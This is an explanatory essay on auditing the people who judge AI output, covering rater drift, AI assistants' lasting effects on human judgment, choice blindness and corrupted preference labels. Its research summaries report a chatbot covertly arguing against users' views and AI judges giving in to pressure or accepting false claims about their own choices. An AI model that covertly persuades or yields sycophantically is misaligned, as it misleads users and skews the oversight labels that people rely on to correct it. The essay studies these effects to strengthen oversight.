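Raters may discover that their guidelines are unclear only by comparing notes. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments that leave a step unstated. In the first set of texts, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.018, so their labels agreed barely more than chance would produce. The organizers then required annotators to write out each argument's premises and conclusion, and later narrowed the definition of controversial content. By the third set, alpha was 0.454. Part of the rise may be due to easier texts, since each set was different. But when alpha was 0.018, the annotators had hardly any shared standard that a meeting could have distorted.

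It is harder to know when the guidelines are clear enough. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot examples to find missing rules, then gave each new example to five independent annotators. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement to real differences of judgment, partly because all five annotators gave different labels only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence, since even five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

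Raters can also share an error without holding a meeting. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators labeled 1,000 Arabic posts that mentioned anxiety and agreed on 511 of them. Two of the paper's authors then checked those 511 labels against the guidelines and changed 120 (23.5%). Some of these changes may not be corrections. The second reviewer saw the first one's proposals, and the paper acknowledges that this may have influenced the result and that the reviewers' own standards may have drifted. Still, a team that discussed only its disagreements would have missed any errors in the 511 labels.

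Agreement rises whether raters clarify their standard or come to share an error, so an auditor needs other evidence to tell which happened. One useful test is to give the amended guidelines to a competent person who did not attend the meeting. If the newcomer reaches the same verdicts, the team has probably written its standard down. If not, the standard may depend on things people said in the meeting. The test cannot show that the standard is right, because clearly written guidelines can still contain a mistake.

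### Recording verdicts before and after

The simplest safeguard is to have each rater enter a verdict and a reason privately before the discussion, and another verdict privately afterward. In this example, two teams judge the same answers in January and December:

| | Approved in January | Approved in December, before the meeting | Approved in December, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 70% | 80% | 70% |
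| Team B | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Team A may have approved too many answers for months before the meeting restored its old standard. Team B kept its standard all year and changed it in the meeting, perhaps for a good reason that the notes explain. An auditor who had only the final column would find no drift in team A and a 10-point shift in team B, so auditors should compare the snapshot with the verdicts from before the meeting.

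Keeping raters' judgments from both before and after a meeting takes little extra work. The NIH collects scores before its panels meet, so *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) could compare them with the final scores. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also kept both sets, for verdicts on AI agents. Two people judged 120 recorded episodes, and on one of three questions they agreed in only 78. After a recalibration, they independently answered that question again for all 120 episodes and agreed in 89. They settled the remaining disagreements in a meeting but preserved the original labels, so anyone with the data can check who changed their answers and in which direction.

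A before-and-after record still needs a comparison group that judges the cases twice without meeting. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyzed two large online forums about technology policy, in which people rated proposals from 0 to 10 before and after discussing them. Randomly chosen control groups completed both surveys without joining the discussions. Opinions in the control groups also moved closer together, so without a control group, an organizer could have credited discussion with convergence that happens anyway.

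Goyal and colleagues also checked whether people's order from most skeptical to most supportive changed. If everyone moves the same proportion of the way toward the average, as one would expect from conformity or regression to the mean, the order stays the same. If some skeptics become supporters and some supporters become skeptics, people may be responding to the arguments. Discussion changed the order more than the repeated survey did on 97% of the questions in one forum and 93% in the other. An auditor could run the same check when raters give scores, although a persuasive bad argument would change the order too.

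Large teams can also split into two groups that discuss the same cases separately. If both groups arrive at the same standard, one forceful colleague is unlikely to have produced it. Whoever runs the meeting can ask the most senior person to speak last, and should leave most of the snapshot out of the discussion.

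## Does an AI system's influence last in judgments people make without it?

An AI system's influence can last, at least for a while. In several experiments, people kept repeating an AI assistant's errors minutes after they lost access to it, and one group of researchers still found some effect of a chatbot's persuasion a month later. Evidence about longer periods is limited, and very little of it comes from people who had worked with an AI system for months.

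How long the influence lasts determines what a snapshot audit can detect. Suppose a nurse approved 70% of a chatbot's medical answers in January, before she had an AI assistant. In December the auditor has her judge the same answers again, a random half with the assistant's suggestions on the screen and the other half without them. She approves 85% with the suggestions and 73% without them, so her unaided judgment has shifted by only 3 points. The other 12 points come from advice that affects her only while she can see it.

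If she normally works with the assistant, the company trains its chatbot on her assisted verdicts, like those behind the 85% figure. An audit without the assistant would therefore miss most of the change in the company's labels, but it is the only way to find out whether her own standard has changed.

### Repeating the errors of an absent assistant

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a simulated diagnosis. Participants looked at images of tissue with 2,500 dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease, which depended on which color was more common. For some participants, a label above each image gave the recommendation of a supposed AI system. The recommendations were correct for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark. People who worked without the AI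 misjudged only about 6% of those ten.

The first experiment, with 169 students, showed that people followed the bad advice while they could see it. The second and third, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, also tested participants without the AI system. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three more experiments, with 175, 198 and 243 people, that tested whether a warning would help. The table gives the share of errors on the kind of image the AI system got wrong.

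| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | AI in first phase (100 people) | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second | Never had AI (99) | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | AI in first phase (98) | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, third | AI in first phase, no warning (84) | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third | AI in first phase, warning (81) | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third | Never had AI, warning (78) | 4% | 6% |

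The influence also spread to images that the AI system had never labeled. The second phase of the 2023 experiments included five images with no right answer, because they had equal numbers of dark and light cells. People who had used the AI system classified more of these images in the direction of its errors than people who had not (on average, 2.9 against 2.2 in one experiment and 3.7 against 2.7 in the other). An overseer could similarly apply an assistant's mistaken rule to borderline cases on which the assistant never gave advice.

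The AI system influenced people even when they noticed its errors. In the third 2023 experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the recommendations. People who had already worked alone were influenced too. Another group in that experiment did the task unaided first, with an error rate of 7%, which rose to 37% once the AI system started advising them.

The warning told people that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the second 2026 experiment, people who read it made about 14% errors in the unaided phase, compared with about 28% for people who did not. The third experiment is less clear. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the lasting effect, because the warned group's 15% did not differ significantly from the 6% of people who never had AI. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's 24% either. Warned people did better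 in the unaided phase of all three experiments, so the warning probably helps somewhat. The warning made no clear difference to how people classified the images with no right answer.

All these experiments measured persistence over minutes. The 2023 paper describes the influence as long-term, but it reports no delay between the assisted and unaided images, and the 2026 online experiments took about 14 minutes.

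Even an effect of this size would be easy to miss in an ordinary snapshot. In the second 2023 experiment, people who had used the AI system had an error rate 13 percentage points higher than people who had not, but only on the kind of image that the system had misjudged. If such cases made up a sixth of a snapshot, as they did in the assisted phase, the overall error rate would shift by about 2 points, and detecting that would take thousands of pairs.

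### Changes in the first answer

Some overseers record their own verdict before they see the AI system's. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that even these first answers can drift. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own.

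Half of the groups were more sad. Before working with the AI system, participants called 49.9% of them sad, so they had no overall bias. During the 300 rounds with the AI system, which leaned toward "sad", participants called an average of 56.3% of the groups sad in their first answers, and 61.4% in the last block. When people saw other people's answers instead, their own answers did not shift.

The AI system had learned its bias from people and exaggerated it. Glickman and Sharot trained it on the answers of 50 earlier participants, who had called 53% of the groups sad, and the trained system called 65% of new groups sad. The exaggeration came from inconsistency in the labels. The system reproduced a 3-point bias when the researchers trained it on accurate labels with that bias, but called every group sad when they used random labels with the same bias.

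A labeling operation could create the same loop by training an assistant on its raters' verdicts and then showing the assistant's suggestions to those raters. The experiment ran the loop only once, with new people at each stage, so it doesn't show how much the bias would grow.

An AI system's lasting influence can also improve people's judgments. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots was traveling to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 percentage points before working with an accurate algorithm to 13.5 afterward. In 2025, Vicente, Matute and colleagues found that a single assistant could have both good and bad lasting effects on medical students' judgments.

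Participants kept receiving advice on other cases a few seconds before giving their first answers, so those answers don't show whether the AI's influence lasts after people stop using it. First answers are easy to collect, though. A company could hide its assistant's suggestion on a small share of cases until the overseer has entered a verdict, and keep a running record of these judgments, which the suggestion on that case could not have affected.

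### Lost skill and acquired bias

An overseer who has worked with an AI system may do worse without it for two reasons. They may have adopted the system's mistaken rule (acquired bias), or they may have become worse at distinguishing good cases from bad ones (lost skill), which can happen even if the system was always right.

An audit that measures only the net shift in approvals can miss a loss of skill. Suppose that 100 of 200 answers deserve approval, and a nurse misjudges a random 10% of both the good and the bad answers in January. She approves 90 good answers and 10 bad ones. By December she misjudges a random 20% of each kind, so she approves 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, and her approval rate is still 50%. Her verdict is expected to flip on 26% of the answers, compared with 18% if her skill had not changed. However, an auditor would need an answer key to know that she had become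 less accurate and not more accurate.

Vicente and Matute's participants had mainly acquired a bias. The AI system had been right on the mirror-image samples, which had 60% dark cells. In the unaided phase of the second 2023 experiment, people who had used the AI misjudged 2% of these samples, compared with 3% for people who had never used it. General carelessness would have raised errors on both kinds of image.

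Lost skill better explains the results of Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. In their study, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot misjudged in advance testing, so participants had little opportunity to learn its errors.

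Participants were about 21 points more accurate with the chatbot's help than before it. But when they judged new items alone right after using the chatbot, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, and accuracy on real items hardly changed. If participants had only become more reluctant to call items fake, they should have recognized more of the real ones. They therefore seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones.

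Participants began each later session after about two weeks without the study's chatbot. Their accuracy at the start of sessions fell by only 6.8 points between weeks 0 and 4, and the confidence interval (a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7) includes zero. Rani and colleagues suggest that people partly recovered between sessions. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so people might have become bored and careless anyway. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out, and the researchers excluded another 10 who failed attention checks.

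Some of what looks like lost skill may be reduced effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and randomly chose some of them to have access to an AI assistant. After 12 problems, they removed the assistant without warning. On the next three problems, the 185 people who had had access to the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the 120 who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. Skipping could therefore account for up to about half of the gap in solved problems.

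The gap was partly an artifact, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant helped weak participants solve enough to stay in. They corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. Among the 585 people they kept, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers did worst, at 65%, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may reflect the kind of people they were.

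People who have just received a dozen instant answers seem more likely to be reluctant to work out the thirteenth than to have forgotten how to multiply fractions in fifteen minutes. For an overseer, the easiest response is often to approve, so a drop in effort could look like greater leniency in an audit.

Research on working professionals is harder to interpret. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Liu and colleagues cite it among largely correlational evidence of lost skill. A hospital's patients, staff and workload can change at the same time as its software, so a decline in doctors' unaided performance would not prove that AI assistance caused it.

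### Evidence that the influence is weak or fades

The best reason to doubt that AI systems gradually reshape people's judgment is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

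Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI systems persuade as well as experiments suggest, and any political campaign can use them, their effects should be visible in the world by now. Tadepalli finds no evidence that they are. Velez and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

This reason is much weaker for overseers. Their job is to read an AI system's output, often with its arguments for why the output is correct, and they may do so hundreds of times a week. Their situation is closer to the open conversation than to using a chatbot that mentions a policy now and then. But an opinion about economic policy is one belief, while an overseer's standard consists of many small judgments, so a chatbot that changes the opinion may not change the standard.

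The 1-point and 21-point figures don't show how fast an effect fades, because that requires measuring opinions more than once after the conversation. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that researchers did this with American voters who had talked to a chatbot that supported the opposing presidential candidate. Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump on average, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris. A month later the effects were weaker but still evident.

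In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 military cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot assistant or a human one. They then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After they gave a first answer, the assistant advised them to minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answer. The robot and the human assistant were about equally persuasive.

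Of those 30, 16 returned to their first answer, but only after the same assistant had given them the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths, in the same sitting. The experiment therefore shows that new advice can reverse the effect of old advice, not that the effect wears off by itself. About a third of the 62 cadets finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their first one had. Reminding overseers of the old standard just before an audit could likewise push their verdicts beyond it.

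### When to hold the audit

An auditor has to give overseers enough time to forget the cases, and also has to decide how long to wait after they last used AI before collecting the second verdicts. The nurse's December audit, for example, can come eleven months after her first verdicts but only one hour after she last saw an AI suggestion. The right wait after AI use depends on what the auditor wants to know.

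An audit an hour after overseers stop using AI detects temporary effects, such as reduced effort, along with any lasting change. This is useful if overseers switch between assisted and unaided work during the day, because it shows how they judge in practice. After a week, the reluctance to work without help may have passed, but the nearest evidence, from the two-week gaps in Rani and colleagues' study, leaves much uncertainty. A shift that remains after two months is more likely to be a lasting change in the person's standard. But overseers may also regain lost skill through practice in that time, so finding no shift would not mean that the labels they gave while using AI were sound.

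To measure fading, an auditor could randomly assign overseers to stop using AI for different lengths of time, and keep a comparison group that never used it. The results might look like this:

| Time since last AI advice | Shift toward approval, AI group | Shift toward approval, comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 9 points | 1 point | 8 points |
| One week | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points |
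| Two months | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points |

In this example, half of the AI system's effect disappears within a week, and a quarter remains after two months. But with 200 independent pairs per group at each date and a 25% flip rate, each difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so none would be significant. Detecting a 4-point difference 80% of the time would take about 2,450 pairs in each group. Few companies could collect that many pairs, or have more than a small part of their staff work without AI for two months. They would learn more per case by concentrating on the kinds of case where they know the AI system errs.

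Laboratory results are a rough guide to what such an audit would find. Vicente and Matute's participants saw 40 or 60 images with advice, fewer cases than a busy rater judges in a day. Longer exposure could strengthen the effect, as it did over the 300 rounds with the faces. But overseers who stay in the job may also hear about the assistant's mistakes from colleagues or users, which could weaken the effect. Many participants followed the wrong label even though the invented disease had a simple rule that anyone could check by looking. Overseers who judge medical advice have more expertise than those participants but seldom have such an easy check.

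Ordinary absences are easier to use as a test than a planned break. An auditor could give the nurse some repeated cases without AI on her last day before a three-week holiday and others on her first day back, assigning the cases to the two days at random. If her verdicts are closer to the January standard after the holiday, the AI system's influence may have faded. Rest could also explain the change, so colleagues who don't use the assistant should take the same test around their own holidays.

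## Can overseers say why their verdicts changed?

Overseers can usually give a reason for a changed verdict, but that reason is weak evidence of what caused the change. In experiments, people have argued fluently for choices they never made, and their explanations looked much like explanations of real choices.

Suppose the nurse rejected an answer about a painkiller in January and approved the same answer in December. When the auditor asks why, she says that the answer states the dose clearly. Even if it does, that doesn't explain the change, because the answer stated the dose just as clearly in January. A reason for the change has to mention something that differed between the two dates, such as a course she took or a manager's complaint about rejections. To give such a reason, she would have to remember how she judged the answer in January. The auditor waited eleven months so that she would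 forget, so she can only reconstruct an explanation.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

Psychologists at Lund University developed a way to test such explanations. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reason, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

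People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, or at most 26% counting suspicions they reported afterward. Johansson and colleagues called this failure choice blindness. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% thought they would notice such a swap if someone tried it.

Some of the reasons people gave fitted only the face they had rejected, so those can't have been the reasons for the choice. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap rated them no differently from the others for emotion, detail or confidence. A follow-up study, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), used word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning on 391 explanations from another 80 people, and found very few differences. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect to recognize an invented reason by its wording.

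The effect also appears with moral opinions, which matter more to most people than a choice between strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a paper form. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The experimenters asked people to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

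Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching the reversals. Even when participants had chosen the very end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals.

### Swapped preferences in a labeling task

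Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on the kind of work overseers do. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better chatbot response in 20 pairs. For half of the pairs, the next page showed only the chosen response, with a prompt to justify the choice. For four pairs per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice.

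Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. They either didn't notice the other 91% or didn't mention them. Wu had AI models sort the justifications by which response each one described, then checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| That this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
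| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

Only the 21% are clear cases of people defending a choice they had not made. In one, a participant had picked a response explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed a response that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its accuracy. The 34.5% may have written from memory without rereading the page. The vague praise could mean people didn't much care which response was better. Participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of their preferences were probably weak.

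In Wu's experiment, the swap came after the participant's click, when a normal labeling platform would already have stored the correct choice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for Wu's claim that unnoticed swaps corrupt the data used to train AI systems. It gives more reason to doubt explanations as a quality check, since a rater asked to explain a label may give a plausible explanation for one that a software error has reversed. Wu mentions such an error in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ratings, where fixing a bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

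### AI judges and mislabeled training data

AI models can also defend choices they did not make. Wu had fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, compare 200 pairs of responses and explain each choice. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

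The models had an advantage over people because their first answer was still in the text they were reading. When Wu had them first state a choice without giving reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still caught nearly every false claim. Pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. So if an auditor's question hints at the preferred answer, the reply may reflect the hint. Newer models may resist such pressure better.

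Showing an AI judge its earlier verdict can bias it toward keeping that verdict. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a language model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it saw that answer labeled as its own, but not when the answer was labeled as another model's.

Wu's last experiment tested whether developers would notice if some of their labels were wrong. Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a set of about 160,000 pairs, then trained reward models on it. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller of two reward models was only 0.9 percentage points less accurate on the test pairs, a drop few developers would investigate.

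A simple calculation explains why accuracy is so insensitive. If 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 10% of all labels are then reversed at random, the share of labels favoring A becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A is still the clear favorite, so a reward model that learns this preference counts as correct. But the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.5, which weakens the signal that trains the chatbot. In Wu's experiment, reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap for the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger one.

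The 0.9-point drop also understates how many individual verdicts changed. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model preferred a different response than before in about 11% of the test pairs, but the changes for the better and for the worse nearly canceled out.

An overseer's drift could do more harm than random reversals, because it is concentrated in borderline cases and tends to go in one direction. Wu tested the effect of concentration by reversing 30% of the labels in two ways. Reversing the labels of the pairs with the smallest score gaps changed the smaller model's preference in 40% of test pairs, while reversing those with the largest gaps changed it in 23%. Wu left the test labels unaltered, but if a company's test labels came from the same raters whose standards had drifted, measured accuracy might not fall at all.

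### How defending an answer can entrench it

Asking people to explain an answer can also change what they think. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people to rate their agreement with 12 political proposals on a tablet, from 0 to 100. The software then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and participants went over those two and two unaltered answers with an experimenter. Half of the participants only confirmed each answer, and the other half also explained it. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. The researchers repeated the experiment with 232 people.

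Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. The table shows the average movement toward the false answer, in points on the scale, for both experiments combined.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and only confirmed it | about 20 | about 10 |
| Accepted the false answer and explained it | about 30 | about 20 |
| Corrected the false answer | 3 to 4 | about 2 |

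A week after people accepted a false answer, their attitudes were still on that answer's side of the scale 41% of the time in one experiment and 47% in the other. For proposals where the software had not changed their answers, their attitudes crossed the middle of the scale only 12% and 17% of the time.

The evidence that explaining adds to the effect is weaker than it looks in the table. The experiments randomized who had to explain their answers, but not who accepted the false ones. People who explained were more likely to spot the alteration, so those who still accepted it may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Across all altered answers, including the corrected ones, explaining increased the initial shift by only about 3 points, which was not significant in either experiment. Talking longer about an accepted false answer made no clear difference either. Explaining may help some people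 notice a false answer but make others more committed to it.

Arguing for a position may change people's views even when they aren't deceived into thinking it is their own. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment by Janis and King in which people argued for an estimate of how many movie theaters would still be open in three years. They knew the estimate was not their own, but they still moved toward it more than a comparison group that did not argue for it.

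If an auditor asks the nurse to defend her December approval, she may become more attached to it, even if it was a mistake. The auditor should discuss the repeated cases only after the nurse has judged them all, because explaining one verdict could influence her next. It is also better to ask her for reasons for and against the answer than to ask why she was right to approve it. Before showing her the January verdict, the auditor should check that it was recorded correctly, since she might adopt a false verdict as her own.

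She may also insist that she never gave the January verdict, but that doesn't prove that the record is wrong. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through an incorrect action.

### People may know more than they report

If someone doesn't mention a swap, that is weak evidence that they missed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer versions of the choice-blindness experiment, one with color photographs for 41 people and one with black-and-white faces for 23. At the time, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps in the first version and 60% in the second. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped, participants correctly identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not mentioned.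 Their pupils had also widened more at swapped pictures than at others, whether or not they mentioned the swap, which suggests surprise.

Many people assumed they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the task. Of the ten people in the first version who never objected, eight said they had explained the swapped pictures as if they had chosen them.

Grassi and colleagues conclude that what looks like choice blindness is often reluctance to speak up. Their evidence is convincing for the color photographs, where people later identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, but weaker for the faces, where they identified only 29%. Some people may have worked out the swaps only afterward, by remembering their original choices. Swaps were also unusually common, making up half of the pictures people had to explain. The card trick with faces and the paper form may have left more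 people truly unaware.

For an auditor, people's reluctance to say that a choice is not theirs is almost as big a problem as their failure to notice. Someone who knows that a choice is not theirs but explains it anyway still gives a reason that played no part in the choice. An overseer may do the same if it thinks that the records or the auditor must be right.

But failing to notice a swap doesn't show that people invent their ordinary reasons. Strandberg and colleagues reject the idea that their participants were irrational. When a form seems to show what you said ten minutes ago, you can sensibly treat it as evidence of what you think.

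People can explain their choices quite accurately when nobody has tampered with those choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies, then reported how much each of nine features, such as size or kitchen quality, had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. For the average participant, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of movies (1 would be a perfect match). Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from what they had picked.

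These people had just made 100 similar choices and reported on them immediately. The nurse would have a much harder time explaining one verdict from eleven months ago. The auditor could instead ask her in both January and December how much she values accuracy, caution and tone, and check each report against that month's verdicts. If she says in December that accuracy matters most, but her December approvals mainly follow tone, her explanation of why a verdict changed deserves less trust.

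### Recording reasons at the first verdict

The best time to ask an overseer for a reason is right after the first verdict, when there is no later verdict to reconcile it with. In January, the nurse could briefly note which facts she had checked and what decided her verdict. In December, she would do the same for every repeated case, without seeing her earlier notes. The January note may still leave out what really led to her verdict.

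The form should ask the same questions whatever the verdict. People usually name a specific fault when they reject something and may write only "fine" when they approve it. If the form asked only for a reason, a change from rejection to approval would make the nurse seem less careful even if she had checked everything both times.

Other people should then compare the two sets of notes without knowing which came first. Hall and colleagues did something similar with transcripts from their moral survey. They removed the experimenters' remarks and every explicit mention of the participant's rating, then had three raters judge from the rest how strongly each participant agreed with the statement. The raters' estimates correlated with the position on the form at 0.59 for real answers and 0.71 for reversed ones. Readers can therefore tell which position a set of reasons supports, but not whether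 the person originally held it.

For the nurse's audit, two pharmacists could read her notes on all 40 cases with changed verdicts and on 40 with unchanged verdicts, with the dates removed and the order shuffled. They would check the facts in the notes against the chatbot's answer and a drug reference. Suppose she noted a correct dose limit in 70% of the changed cases in January but 30% in December, and in 70% of the unchanged cases both times. It would then seem likely that she had approved some answers because she had stopped checking the dose. If she instead cited a drug interaction in December that she had missed in January, that would suggest she had learned. The unchanged cases are needed for comparison because she may have started writing shorter notes about everything.

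Pharmacists can check whether a dose is right, but they can't check in the same way whether an answer is too blunt. In such cases, they can only report that the nurse now gives different reasons. They may also prefer the current standard because they share it, even if they don't know the dates.

Writing down reasons might change how overseers judge, perhaps by making them more careful or more attached to their first standard. To test this, the auditor can ask for reasons on only a random half of the January cases and compare the flip rates of the two halves. With 100 cases in each half and a flip rate of about 20%, the difference would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the test would detect only a large effect.

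## Can the pattern of changes separate corruption from learning?

An auditor can use the pattern of changed verdicts to tell corruption from learning only where the two would change different verdicts. With an answer key, the auditor can often find such cases. Where both causes would produce the same verdicts, repeating more cases won't help.

### When two causes predict the same verdicts

The nurse approved 30 answers in December that she had rejected in January, perhaps because of a pharmacology course or perhaps because she had stopped checking doses. Bayes' rule gives the effect that her verdicts should have on an auditor's opinion:

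odds of learning after the audit = odds before × P(verdicts if learning) / P(verdicts if corruption)

If both explanations predict exactly the verdicts she gave, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A larger sample would only make us more certain of a pattern that both explanations predict.

The odds do change if the explanations make different predictions. Suppose a wrong dose would appear in 5% of a well-trained nurse's new approvals and in 30% of a careless nurse's. Each wrong dose among the 30 answers then multiplies the odds of corruption over learning by six, and each right dose reduces them by about a quarter. The auditor has to estimate both percentages, though, and the nurse may have taken the course and also become careless.

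Some rival explanations make different predictions only under special conditions. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) compares two accounts of why people who doubt an AI assistant might later judge better without it. In the first, doubt makes them check its answers more often. In the second, it also makes each check more thorough. Both accounts predict that doubters will do better when checking is optional, but only the second predicts an advantage when the task forces everyone to check. In one of Trattner's simulations, that advantage was just 0.5 points. Detecting a net shift of that size would take about 31,000 pairs of verdicts, even at a flip rate of 10%. An affordable audit may therefore fail to separate two causes even when they predict different verdicts.

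### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

Rising accuracy on cases with a known answer is the most obvious sign of learning. If the nurse approved twelve wrong doses in January and only three of the same twelve in December, it would be unreasonable to suspect corruption.

The auditor has to measure this accuracy without AI help. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in high school mathematics. Students with an AI tutor scored 36 points out of 100 higher than others during practice, but the researchers detected no difference on an exam taken minutes later without the tutor.

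Even unaided accuracy combines discrimination, which is how well a judge tells violations from harmless cases, with the judge's threshold for flagging one. Suppose a judge flags 80% of violations and 20% of harmless cases. After learning, the judge might flag 90% and 10%. In the standard model of such decisions, a judge forms an impression of how bad each case looks and flags it if the impression exceeds the threshold. The impressions of harmless cases and of violations each follow a bell curve, and for this judge the two curves are about 1.7 standard deviations apart. If only the threshold falls, the curves stay where they are, so a judge who now flags 90% of violations must also flag about 34% of harmless cases:

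z(0.90) − z(0.34) ≈ z(0.80) − z(0.20) ≈ 1.7

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations.

| | Violations flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Accuracy if 90% of cases are violations | Accuracy if 10% are violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| After learning | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| After lowering the threshold | 90% | 34% | 88% | 68% |

An auditor who repeated only violations, perhaps because the company most fears missing them, would see accuracy rise from 80% to 90% for both judges. Adding a few harmless cases hardly helps if the auditor looks only at overall accuracy, because distinguishing 88% from 90% would take thousands of cases. The share of harmless cases flagged is far more informative, since one judge would flag about 10 out of 100 and the other about 34.

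Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on violations and the accuracy on harmless cases, doesn't depend on the mix of cases. But as Trattner points out, it can still rise just because people become more cautious, if they were too accepting at first. For example, a judge who flags 50% of violations and 5% of harmless cases tells the two apart about as well as one who flags 80% and 20%, but balanced accuracy is about 73% for the first judge and 80% for the second. A judge who only lowered their threshold for flagging would therefore seem to have become more skilled, so auditors should report both flag rates.

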